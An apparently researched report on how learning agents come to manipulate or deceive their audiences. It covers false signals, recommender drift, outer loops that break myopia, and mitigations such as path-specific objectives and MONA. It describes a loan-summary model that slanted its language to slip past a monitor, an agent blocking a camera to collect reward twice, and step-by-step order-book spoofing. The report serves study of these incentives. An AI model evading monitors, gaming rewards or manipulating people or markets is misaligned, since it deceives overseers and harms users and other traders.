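# How learning agents come to exploit their influence on others' beliefs

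## How an action can pay by changing what others believe

The success of many automated systems depends on what other people or programs do. A trading program profits when somebody takes the other side of a trade at a good price. A poker program wins the pot when its opponent folds, a recommender system scores when a user clicks, and developers train chatbots partly on the approval of human raters. Each of these systems can improve its results by doing its task better, but also by changing what others believe, so that they trade, fold, click or approve when they otherwise would not have.

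Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy rises if it predicts better, but also if its recommendations change the users, or drive some of them away, until the remaining audience is easier to predict. For news recommendation, the researchers call this second route a form of cheating, and they attribute it to the designers' instructions, which specified the goal but not the means. Nobody told the system to mislead anyone, and how it ends up doing something similar depends largely on how it learns.

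### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step, the program, called the agent, receives a description of its environment's current state, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state, and training changes the policy. Nobody gives the agent a list of correct actions, so it must sometimes try actions that have not yet brought reward, in case they do.

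What the agent learns to maximise is the expected return, a sum of rewards over time in which later ones may count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the agent's horizon, or how far into the future it counts rewards when valuing an action. An agent with γ at 0 is myopic and counts only the immediate reward, while one with γ near 1 will take a loss now for a larger gain later.

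Sutton and Barto advise designers to base reward on what they want achieved, not on their ideas about how to achieve it. Designers should reward a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game. This is sensible for chess, but it means the reward doesn't depend on whether a method is acceptable. A method the designers would have ruled out, had they thought of it, earns the same reward as any other that achieves the goal.

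The chapter also has a convention that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. This includes a robot's own motors and, by the same rule, the people who buy from a trading program, along with their opinions and habits. The agent needs no separate category for them. For the learner, a price rising after a certain message is the same sort of fact as an arm moving after a certain voltage.

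### The belief channel

A belief here means any estimate that another participant, human or machine, uses to choose its actions. The participants who observe the agent's actions and respond to them are its audience. The belief channel is the causal path from the agent's action, through what the audience believes and then does, to the agent's reward. Step by step:

1. The agent acts.
2. The audience observes the action, or some trace of it.
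3. The observation changes an estimate that the audience relies on.
4. The audience behaves differently because of the new estimate.
5. That behaviour raises or lowers the agent's reward.

Spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand, involves all five steps. If any step fails, the action brings no gain. The message may go unread, readers may discount it, or a convinced reader may buy from a competitor. Some actions affect other participants without changing their beliefs. A program that jams a rival's connection gains by keeping the rival out of the market, whatever the rival believes.

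*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition of belief by Ward and colleagues that is based on behaviour, so it can apply even to a pricing algorithm. A participant believes a statement if it acts as though it observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it observed the statement to be false. An experimenter can test this by changing what the participant sees. For example, a buyer who pays 13 after a message, but would have paid 10 on learning that the message was false, believed it. If the buyer would have paid 13 either way, the payment is not evidence of belief or disbelief.

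An agent's conduct at step 1 can be a poor guide to what happens at steps 3 and 4. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static cards, gave their final view, and faced tasks that included committing money. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in its instructions, so the experiments don't show an agent discovering manipulation on its own. They counted the model's manipulative cues and measured the changes in belief and behaviour, and found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the model's success.

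### A seller with a false signal

Suppose an agent holds one unit of a good that buyers will pay 10 for. Before selling, it can spend 1 to send a false signal, such as a message that a large order is on its way. The signal has a 50% chance of raising the price buyers will pay to 13. Otherwise, the price stays at 10.

| First action | Reward at step one | Expected price at step two | Expected total |
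|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Signal, and buyers respond half the time | −1 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Signal, and buyers ignore it | −1 | 10 | 9 |

The signal gains 0.5 on average if buyers respond and loses 1 if they ignore it. It breaks even when one buyer in three responds.

A very simple learner in the seller's place could keep a running average of the reward that followed each of its two first actions. It mostly picks the action with the higher average and occasionally tries the other. What it learns depends on which rewards enter the averages. If the averages include only the first step's reward, silence averages 0 and the signal averages −1. The learner may send the signal while exploring, but it records a loss each time, so more trials would not change its preference. The signal still raises the price half the time, but the gain from that rise never enters the signal's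 average.

If the learner counts what it earns in both steps, staying silent averages 10. Signaling brings in either 12 or 9 on a single trial, and its average approaches 10.5 over many trials, so the learner comes to signal first and then sell. It stores only two numbers, and neither represents the buyers or their beliefs. The buyers' psychology affects what it learns only through how often 13 turns up.

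The threshold between these cases is a discount factor of γ = 2/3, because the signal increases the agent's return only when −1 + 11.5γ exceeds 10γ.

Even a farsighted learner can miss the signal's advantage. The first trial brings in 9 half the time, and a learner that gave up then would stay silent for good. The signal's outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.5 and its advantage is only 0.5, so it takes about 36 trials before the advantage reaches twice the standard error. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note more generally that a system can have an incentive to influence people and not act on it, because of limited data, too little training or low capacity.

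A short horizon does not always protect the audience. The seller needs a long horizon only because its loss comes a step before its gain. When the audience responds at once, as when a reader clicks on a misleading headline, even a myopic learner receives the full benefit. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that some of the clickbait on social media spread this way, though they add that supply and demand for such posts probably also played a part.

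Reward led the learner to the sequence, which is what it means for an agent to discover manipulation. The seller's menu had two entries, neither labeled "manipulative", and the learner had no information that the message was false.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a similar case in a trained language model. The model summarised loan applications, and a second copy read the summaries and decided on the loans. The experimenters had biased their synthetic data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still steered the second copy's decisions.

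Language models can also learn to write manipulatively without reward, by imitating human text, including novels. A model that has only done this has not learned that manipulation increases reward.

### Influence, exploitation, manipulation and deception

An agent has influence whenever its actions change what others believe or do. Almost any system that interacts with people has some influence, and much of it is welcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a program that warns drivers of an imminent collision. The drivers heed the warning and brake, which prevents the crash and makes the program's prediction false, as its designers intended.

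An agent exploits its influence when it chooses an action because of what it gains by changing what others believe. The collision program need not do this. If its designers train it only on accuracy, drivers who brake make its predictions less accurate. A program that picks the order of maths exercises, and earns reward when pupils do well later, does exploit its influence on what pupils believe, but people don't object to this. Carroll and colleagues use the maths program to argue against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Such a rule avoids hard arguments about which changes in people are harmful, but it would also classify ordinary teaching as manipulation.

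Saying that a seller signals because of how buyers respond can suggest more thought than there is. Smith and colleagues borrow a contrast from research on animals. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs has a view of how the opponent will read the bet, and would play differently if that view changed. The seller with two averages resembles the dog. If buyers suddenly became sceptical, it would keep paying for signals until enough losses had pulled the average below 10, whereas the bluffer would stop at once. The buyers' response still explains why the seller signals, since it would have learned not to signal if buyers had never responded during training. Behavioural definitions of intent also rely on comparisons of this sort. Smith and colleagues guess that the loan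 model was also acting on reflex, given how narrow its training was, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

This report uses "manipulation" to mean exploitation that misleads the audience or bypasses its judgement, though definitions vary. One of the broadest is in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). Under that definition, a system manipulates a person if the person responds in a way that benefits the system for any of three reasons: something bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the system penalises refusal. The definition requires neither intent nor harm. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also covers jokes, stories that play on emotions and graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, but they prefer to identify such cases first and judge them afterwards.

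Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their scheme, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. A chatbot that openly threatens to end the conversation unless the user gives in would be manipulating on the first account but coercing on theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also ties manipulation to the target's lack of full awareness. Akbulut and colleagues emphasize deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, which they count as a harm even when the attempt fails.

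European law requires greater harm but is less strict about intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can therefore apply even if nobody meant to manipulate, but it does not cover an emotional appeal that is transparent and accurate. Overpaying by 3 would hardly count as significant harm to a buyer.

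Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. A recommender may manipulate users without their believing anything false, for example by exploiting their reluctance to abandon a long video series after spending hours on it. Deception also doesn't require false statements. Someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can make it seem more dangerous than it is by talking about real recent crashes.

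Kenton and colleagues adapt their definition of deception from biologists who study animal signals. A receiver registers something from a signaller, which may be silence, and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The response would be appropriate if a certain thing were true, but that thing is false. Requiring a benefit separates deception from plain error, and the designers of an AI system can often check the benefit against its training objective. White lies count, because the definition applies whether or not the receiver also benefits.

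The seller meets every condition. Some buyers see the message and pay 3 more, as they might reasonably do if a large order were coming. The seller profits, and there is no order. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception functionally, without reference to intentions. Carroll and colleagues report that many other definitions require the deceiver to intend to produce a belief it takes to be false. The seller's two running averages contain nothing that could count as a belief about large orders, so under those definitions it deceives nobody. It would be harder to say the same of a program that tracked whether orders were coming and sent the message only when none were and the buyers seemed likely to believe it.

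## Which training signals reward influence on others

The seller with the false signal learned to send it only when its averages included the later sale, though the buyers were equally gullible either way. Whether a learner comes to exploit its influence therefore depends both on whether doing so would benefit it and on which consequences the training method credits to which action. Designers can decide how to assign that credit without thinking about influence.

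Krueger and colleagues study this problem as auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learning system's data that the system's own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender causes this kind of shift if its readers grow fonder of whatever it shows them. The data also shifts when a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

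### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at better-than-chance rates, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

A news recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict. The incentive stays hidden if the recommender learns from each click in isolation, because it never connects today's article with next month's readership. An outer loop that compares several recommenders and copies the most accurate one could reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard.

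This makes the absence of the exploit hard to interpret, because a system that leaves its audience alone may be unable to learn the exploit or may not have learned it yet. Krueger and colleagues avoided this problem by building two tests so simple that they could be confident any revealed incentive would show up in behaviour.

### A wrong guess that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step and is penalised by the squared error of each guess. Both numbers are drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other's variance drops to zero at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable.

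For a target with mean zero and variance v, the expected squared error of a guess g is v + g². A guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error now and removes the other target's variance, σ², from the error one step later. If both steps count equally, this guess lowers the total error whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. A learner that adjusts its guesses only to reduce the current error will still move back towards zero, however large σ² is.

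The random numbers stand in for an audience that a system can make more predictable. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out the same trade for forecasts that affect what they forecast, as when a traffic prediction sends drivers down another road. Their forecaster predicts a yes-or-no event and pays the squared error. If the event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected loss is

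(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which a forecaster normally has to accept but here can reduce by pushing p towards 0 or 1.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the public's reaction to a forecast moves that probability a quarter of the way towards the announced figure. Announcing 60% is exactly right and gives an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 65% raises the true probability to 61.25%, so the forecast is off by 3.75 points, but the expected squared error falls to 0.23875, the lowest possible. This small gain comes entirely from making the outcome more certain, even though the forecast is less accurate.

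The reward for influence also depends on timing. If people respond only after the forecaster has received its score, a forecaster that optimizes for a single period reports the true probability. When Tsoy and colleagues add a second period, the first forecast becomes biased, because a small error in it makes the later event easier to predict.

Developers usually retrain a model by refitting it to the latest data and taking the audience as given, so ordinary retraining does not aim to influence that audience. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces, from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Refitting would not change a stable model, even if another model could get a lower loss by producing data that are easier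 to predict.

Some researchers now aim for the optimal model. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a method that compares the losses of slightly different deployed models to estimate the effect of the population's response. The method doesn't need a model of why people respond.

### A dilemma against one's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

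| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more reward now, whatever it did last time, while cooperating raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return if the discount factor γ is above 1/2, but Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should be myopic and defect. They count cooperation as a failure because here it means giving up reward now to change the environment for later.

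Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common outer loop that runs many learners side by side. Every few steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations now often failed both tests, even though the learners still followed their myopic rule and the score still measured the same thing.

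Larger populations failed more often, and so did those that copied more frequently. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual member that happens to cooperate or guess high, and frequent copying gives that member's behavior more chances to spread.

### Why myopic learners cooperated

A training signal can reward influence on others when an outer loop lengthens the effective horizon. The outer loop ranks learners by their reward on the last step of the interval, which depends partly on what they did the step before. On that last step, a learner that has been cooperating scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −1/2, so the outer loop keeps the cooperator even though the inner rule gives no credit for the earlier cooperation.

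That cannot explain why cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation between present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it tends to receive the benefit of its earlier move.

For example, in a group of five cooperators, each earns 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a neighbour with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy also earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 and ranks last. A defector does well only on its first step of defecting, so once both have defected twice in a row, the remaining cooperators outrank them.

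The researchers tested each of the two causes without the other. They first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected under the horizon explanation.

They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount rate of zero. Like the seller, this learner chooses by each action's running average reward. If its previous move were equally likely to be either action, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so it would defect. But its moves come in streaks. When it switches to defection, the first defection earns 1/2 and each later one earns −1/2, until defection's average falls below cooperation's. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time.

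Across a larger set, 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation when the researchers planted a memory of a bad defection and fixed the starting state as cooperation. Without this setup, the learner always defected. Some learners kept cooperating through runs of 50,000 steps, so the cooperation was not just a result of slow early learning. A discount rate of zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour, though in this example non-myopic behaviour appeared only with an unusual starting setup.

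### When a longer horizon helps the audience

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that shorter horizons are not always safer, even when designers can enforce them. A longer horizon does make more kinds of influence possible, and it gives slow ones time to produce a net reward. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, which gives a reward of −100, but likes every later one, each worth 100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him.

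A longer horizon can, however, discourage clickbait. Clickbait earns reward even for a myopic recommender, but it reduces users' trust later, so a farsighted recommender may stop serving it. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### A simulated news recommender

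Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network picks the top article for each visitor. Users become more interested in any topic the site shows them, and user types that like what they see visit more often. The researchers wrote both effects into the simulation, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality", so users were bound to change. They wanted to know whether an outer loop would increase the change.

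In one experiment, 20 trials used population-based training and 20 did not. Each trial had 20 recommenders, and the training copied the most accurate one every ten steps. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and sped up the change in which users visited. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

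Accuracy alone could explain some of this, because a recommender that knows what people like keeps showing it to them. The researchers therefore compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Training with the outer loop produced more shift than plain training above 60% accuracy, and less below it. They think this is because only fairly strong recommenders could learn to respond to the incentive. The pattern held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalties changed faster than interests.

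### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. The designer runs several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit arrives after it has moved on and goes to a rival. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so a learner that gives up reward to improve an environment lowers its own rank.

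In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the rate of plain learners, and every Q-learning run passed. The exception was small populations with very short intervals, where ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news recommender simulation, swapping recommenders between copies of the environment had no significant effect on how far or how fast the audience shifted under population-based training. The copies start with identical users but drift apart, so each swap places a recommender among users whose tastes a different one has shaped. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) adds that each learner eventually returns to copies it has already visited, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence users without removing it. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, swapping slowed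 learning at first and so reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

### Drawing the path from action to reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt begin with a causal influence diagram, which shows how an agent's action reaches its reward. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward, and whatever lies between them, with arrows showing what affects what. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. In the diagram, this appears as a chain of arrows from the decision, through the event, to the reward. The belief channel is a chain of this kind that passes through what the audience believes.

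Without such a chain, the agent has no incentive to control the thing in the middle, but a chain doesn't guarantee that it has one. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves only that at least one model with the same arrows contains an incentive. The seller's diagram has the same arrows whether half the buyers respond to the signal or one in ten do, but the signal loses money if only one in ten respond.

A causal influence diagram should represent the training method as well as the environment. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different algorithms and ways of training can produce different diagrams. For a myopic learner in the dilemma, only today's reward counts, so the diagram has no arrow from today's move to a later reward, though an outer loop can add one.

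### Withholding credit for influence

A path-specific objective removes the unwanted chain from the calculation of reward while leaving it in the world. The designer first chooses a variable to protect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call such variables delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what value they should have and easy to do harm by deliberately pushing on them. A person's political beliefs are an example, and so is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to manipulate. The designer then picks a default action, such as doing nothing, and scores every other action by this rule:

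credit for an action = the return it would bring if the protected variable behaved as it would have under the default

If the rule is applied to the seller, with buyers' beliefs protected and silence as the default, it sets the price of the good at 10 whatever the seller does. Signalling earns −1 + 10 = 9 and silence earns 10, so the seller stays silent no matter how gullible the buyers are or how far ahead it looks. If buyers came to expect a large order for some other reason, the seller could still sell to them at 13.

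Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea on an agent that had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long path earned a reward of 1. The short path earned 10, but a person was standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short path. When training removed the incentive to move the person, the agent took the long path. They then made this agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short path, using an opening it would not have created on purpose.

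In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' interests from the recommender's influence but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly win visitors by serving them well. The outer loop now ranked recommenders by how accurate they would have been if users' interests had not responded to them. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in interests, while loyalty changed about as much as before. There was no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training time rose by less than 15%.

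Users' tastes still drifted somewhat, because users in the simulation grow fonder of anything they see. Even a recommender that chose at random shifted their tastes a little. The method removes the incentive to influence users but doesn't prevent side effects. It protects people only if the variable is stable, meaning that it is rarely harmed unless an agent is trying to influence it. One counterexample can show that a variable is unstable, but the researchers know of no general way to prove that one is stable.

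The designer also has to know a good deal in advance:

- which variables exist and what affects what, including every route by which the action reaches the protected variable;
- the current value of the protected variable, which is hard to measure when it is a belief;
- how that variable would have changed under the default action;
- which variables deserve protection, which is a moral decision.

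Predicting the default is the main technical obstacle. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot separate the credit an agent earned through the protected variable from the credit it earned in other ways, because the same intermediate events contribute to both. A simulator can separate them by replaying the same moment with a different action. Without one, the designer must estimate how the variable would have evolved by itself or assume it stays at its starting value. That assumption is reasonable for a short visit to a website, but less so for a person's political opinions over a year.

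### Short horizons with farsighted approval

A myopic agent, which counts only the current step, cannot learn long plans from reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent myopic but adds an overseer, who approves each action according to how much they expect it to help later. The agent maximises that approval plus any immediate reward, so it learns a long plan only if the overseer can see how its steps will help.

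The experiment with slanted loan summaries, described earlier, comes from this work. In its synthetic data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time, so a model could get much more reward by slipping nationality past the monitor. Ordinary RL passed the reward for the final decision back to the summary, and the model learned to slant its summaries. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the decision reward back, and its model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality. Changing only the nationality on test applications sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but hardly affected the MONA model's.

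The protection depends on where approval comes from. In another run, the researchers had a frozen copy of the decision-maker read each summary and used the score of its decision as the approval. The slanting returned because a summary that swayed the frozen reader now earned credit immediately. Asking better forecasters to supply the approval could fail in a similar way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and bid the price up, and the overseer would then reward the trick without learning of it.

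MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to sway the overseer on the current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA cannot stop a chatbot from flattering a user within a single reply. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because it gives up strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, whether good or bad.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with approval from a trained classifier, as it might be used in practice. The task is a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In the original MONA data, ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, Heath also saw no cheating, but the agent completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most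 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent had mostly not learned to do anything well, and its lack of cheating is weak evidence of how agents would behave under learned approval after full training.

### Outer loops around deployed systems

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule called consequence-invariance. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happened because of its predictions could count for or against it in training. It could still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. The rule also forbids developers from choosing among saved versions of a model based on their errors after deployment, since that would favour versions that had made the world easier to predict. The proposal is theoretical, and its safety proof relies on assumptions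 about training that nobody has yet tested in a full system.

Chatbot companies routinely do what the rule forbids. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes production chat models whose developers test every update by randomly assigning live users to the new model or the current one. The developers judge the update mainly by the change in engagement. The training signal can also have a long horizon. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares users' reactions to Meta's assistant by how well they correlate with whether people still use it in their second week.

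Choosing models by engagement selects for whatever raises it, including better answers. This resembles the outer loop in the tests, which used a population of 1,000 learners, although a company compares far fewer models. The company also can't tell from a rise in engagement alone how the model achieved it.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model can win such a comparison by changing its users. If developers score models on how well they handle the requests they receive, a model can raise its score by steering people towards easier requests, for instance by ending its replies with an offer to do a simple follow-up task. It can then outscore its rival even if it would answer the same requests no better. Users' habits can also work against a better model. People who have learned that the old model writes badly on difficult subjects stop asking for such writing, so a new model that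 does it well may get few chances to show it.

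## How trading algorithms learn to place misleading orders

Developers usually train a trading algorithm on profit, often with a penalty for risk. On most exchanges, other traders can see the algorithm's waiting orders and use them to guess where the price is going. An order can therefore make money by changing what those traders expect, even if it is never executed.

### How an order book works

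Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset at stated prices. A limit order, such as one to buy 100 shares at 9.99 or less, names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody is selling at that price, the order joins the book. The highest offer to buy in the book is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. If these are 9.99 and 10.01, the spread between them is 0.02 and the midpoint is 10.

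A market order trades at once at the best price available. Someone who sells by market order here gets 9.99, half the spread below the midpoint, and the trader whose bid was waiting there gains the same amount. A waiting order therefore gets a better price than a market order, but it may never fill. Orders at the same price fill in the sequence they arrived. Traders can cancel a waiting order at any time, and often do for ordinary reasons, such as news that changes the asset's value. Market makers keep orders on both sides of the book and try to earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the ask.

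Traders watch the book for signs of supply and demand. According to Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), when orders pile up on one side, the market interprets this as a shift in how many investors want to buy or sell. Spoofing takes advantage of that interpretation. A spoofer who wants to buy proceeds like this:

1. It places a large sell order that it does not want to fill.
2. It places a smaller buy order at the best bid.
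3. Other traders see the extra selling interest and expect the price to drop.
4. Some of them sell immediately by market order, and one of these sales fills the spoofer's bid.
5. The spoofer cancels the large order.

A spoofer who wants to sell does the reverse. Either way, the spoofer avoids paying the spread and waits less time to trade. The risk is that someone fills the large order before the spoofer cancels it. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, which is an awkward test to apply to a learning algorithm.

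### Apple's order book in April 2023

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, used Nasdaq data to examine how trading varies with the state of the book. They measured the imbalance between the two sides:

imbalance = (volume at best bid − volume at best ask) / (volume at best bid + volume at best ask)

They call the book sell-heavy when this is below −1/3, which means that more than twice as many shares are waiting at the ask as at the bid. A buy-heavy book is above 1/3, and a neutral one is in between. These are their figures for Apple, with the volume per second worked out from the two rows above it:

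| | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell market orders per second | 0.606 | 0.179 | 0.058 |
| Average size in shares | 64 | 103 | 135 |
| Shares sold per second | 39 | 18 | 8 |
| Chance that a new bid fills within a second | 22% | 15% | 12% |
| Chance that a new ask fills within a second | 10% | 13% | 19% |

Sell market orders arrive more than three times as often in a sell-heavy book as in a neutral one. The orders are smaller, so selling volume only about doubles, but that still helps anyone waiting to buy.

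On average, Apple stock had 583 shares waiting at the best bid and about 600 at the best ask. At those levels, an extra sell order of 570 shares would make the book sell-heavy.

However, these figures come from sorting moments of ordinary trading by the state of the book, so they show an association, not the measured effect of false orders. Bad news about Apple could fill the book with sell orders and also cause a rush of market sales, without either causing the other. Queue length is another possible explanation. A book is often sell-heavy because few shares are waiting at the bid, so a new bid there has a short queue ahead of it. A spoofer who adds sell orders does not shorten that queue, and may improve its chance of buying by less than the table suggests.

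### A market maker that can tip the book

The researchers used these figures to build a model of a market maker that leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm. The latest version is in Gabriel García Arenas's Oxford thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025). At each step, the algorithm knows only whether the book is sell-heavy, neutral or buy-heavy, and how much inventory it holds. Inventory is negative if it has sold more than it owns. Its reward is

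reward = change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

where α is its aversion to holding inventory. The model values the asset at the midpoint, so a limit order that fills earns half the spread and a market order costs half the spread. The price is as likely to rise as to fall, which means that holding inventory brings risk but no expected profit.

The algorithm can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade one unit by market order, or do nothing. Limit orders expire after one step, and in the model at most one unit of a large order fills. A large order will probably tilt the order book towards its own side by the next step. The order itself has expired by then, so the tilt depends on other traders having added their own orders or being slow to react. García Arenas argues from the data for this effect, but the data contain no experiment that measures how often it would happen.

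In the thesis, a sequence is manipulative if it starts with a large order that works against the market maker's need to reduce its inventory. A market maker with shares to sell manipulates if it places a large buy order, the order book becomes buy-heavy, and it then places a sell order. The rule is reversed for a market maker that needs to buy. The 2023 version counted any large order followed by a limit order on the other side as manipulation, regardless of the market maker's inventory. García Arenas uses "spoofing" only for cases in which the market maker would prefer the large order not to fill.

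The Apple figures show why such a sequence can be profitable. Suppose the market maker holds some shares and the book is sell-heavy. This simplified example ignores the inventory penalty, covers only the next two seconds, and assumes a large order always tips the book. Without a large order, the probabilities for the book a second later are 0.42 for still sell-heavy, 0.37 for neutral and 0.21 for buy-heavy. The market maker then places whichever order is most likely to fill.

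| First order | Chance it fills | Chance the next order fills | Expected income, in half-spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sell | 10.5% | 18.8% | 0.293 |
| Small buy | 22.0% | 18.8% | 0.407 |
| Large buy | 22.0% | 19.1% | 0.411 |

The large buy order does slightly better. It is followed by a sale, which reduces inventory, while the best order after a small buy is usually another buy. A mild inventory penalty therefore increases the large order's advantage over the small buy. A severe penalty favours selling immediately.

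### When any optimal learner would manipulate

García Arenas proves that manipulation is optimal for some range of α under these conditions:

- Sell orders are most likely to fill in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders.
- In a buy-heavy book, a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order, and the reverse holds in a sell-heavy book.
- A large order makes the book more likely than usual to tip towards its side.
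- The chance of selling in a buy-heavy book is close enough to the chance of buying in a sell-heavy one.

The result covers market makers that need to sell when the order book is sell-heavy, or need to buy when it is buy-heavy. A further condition determines which of the two would also manipulate a neutral book. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that doesn't meet them may still be manipulated.

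The theorem implies that any learning method would learn to manipulate if it found the best action for every state. That includes Q-learning, which the earlier seller and dilemma examples used in simple forms. The proof doesn't establish whether a real trading program would find those actions, or how quickly.

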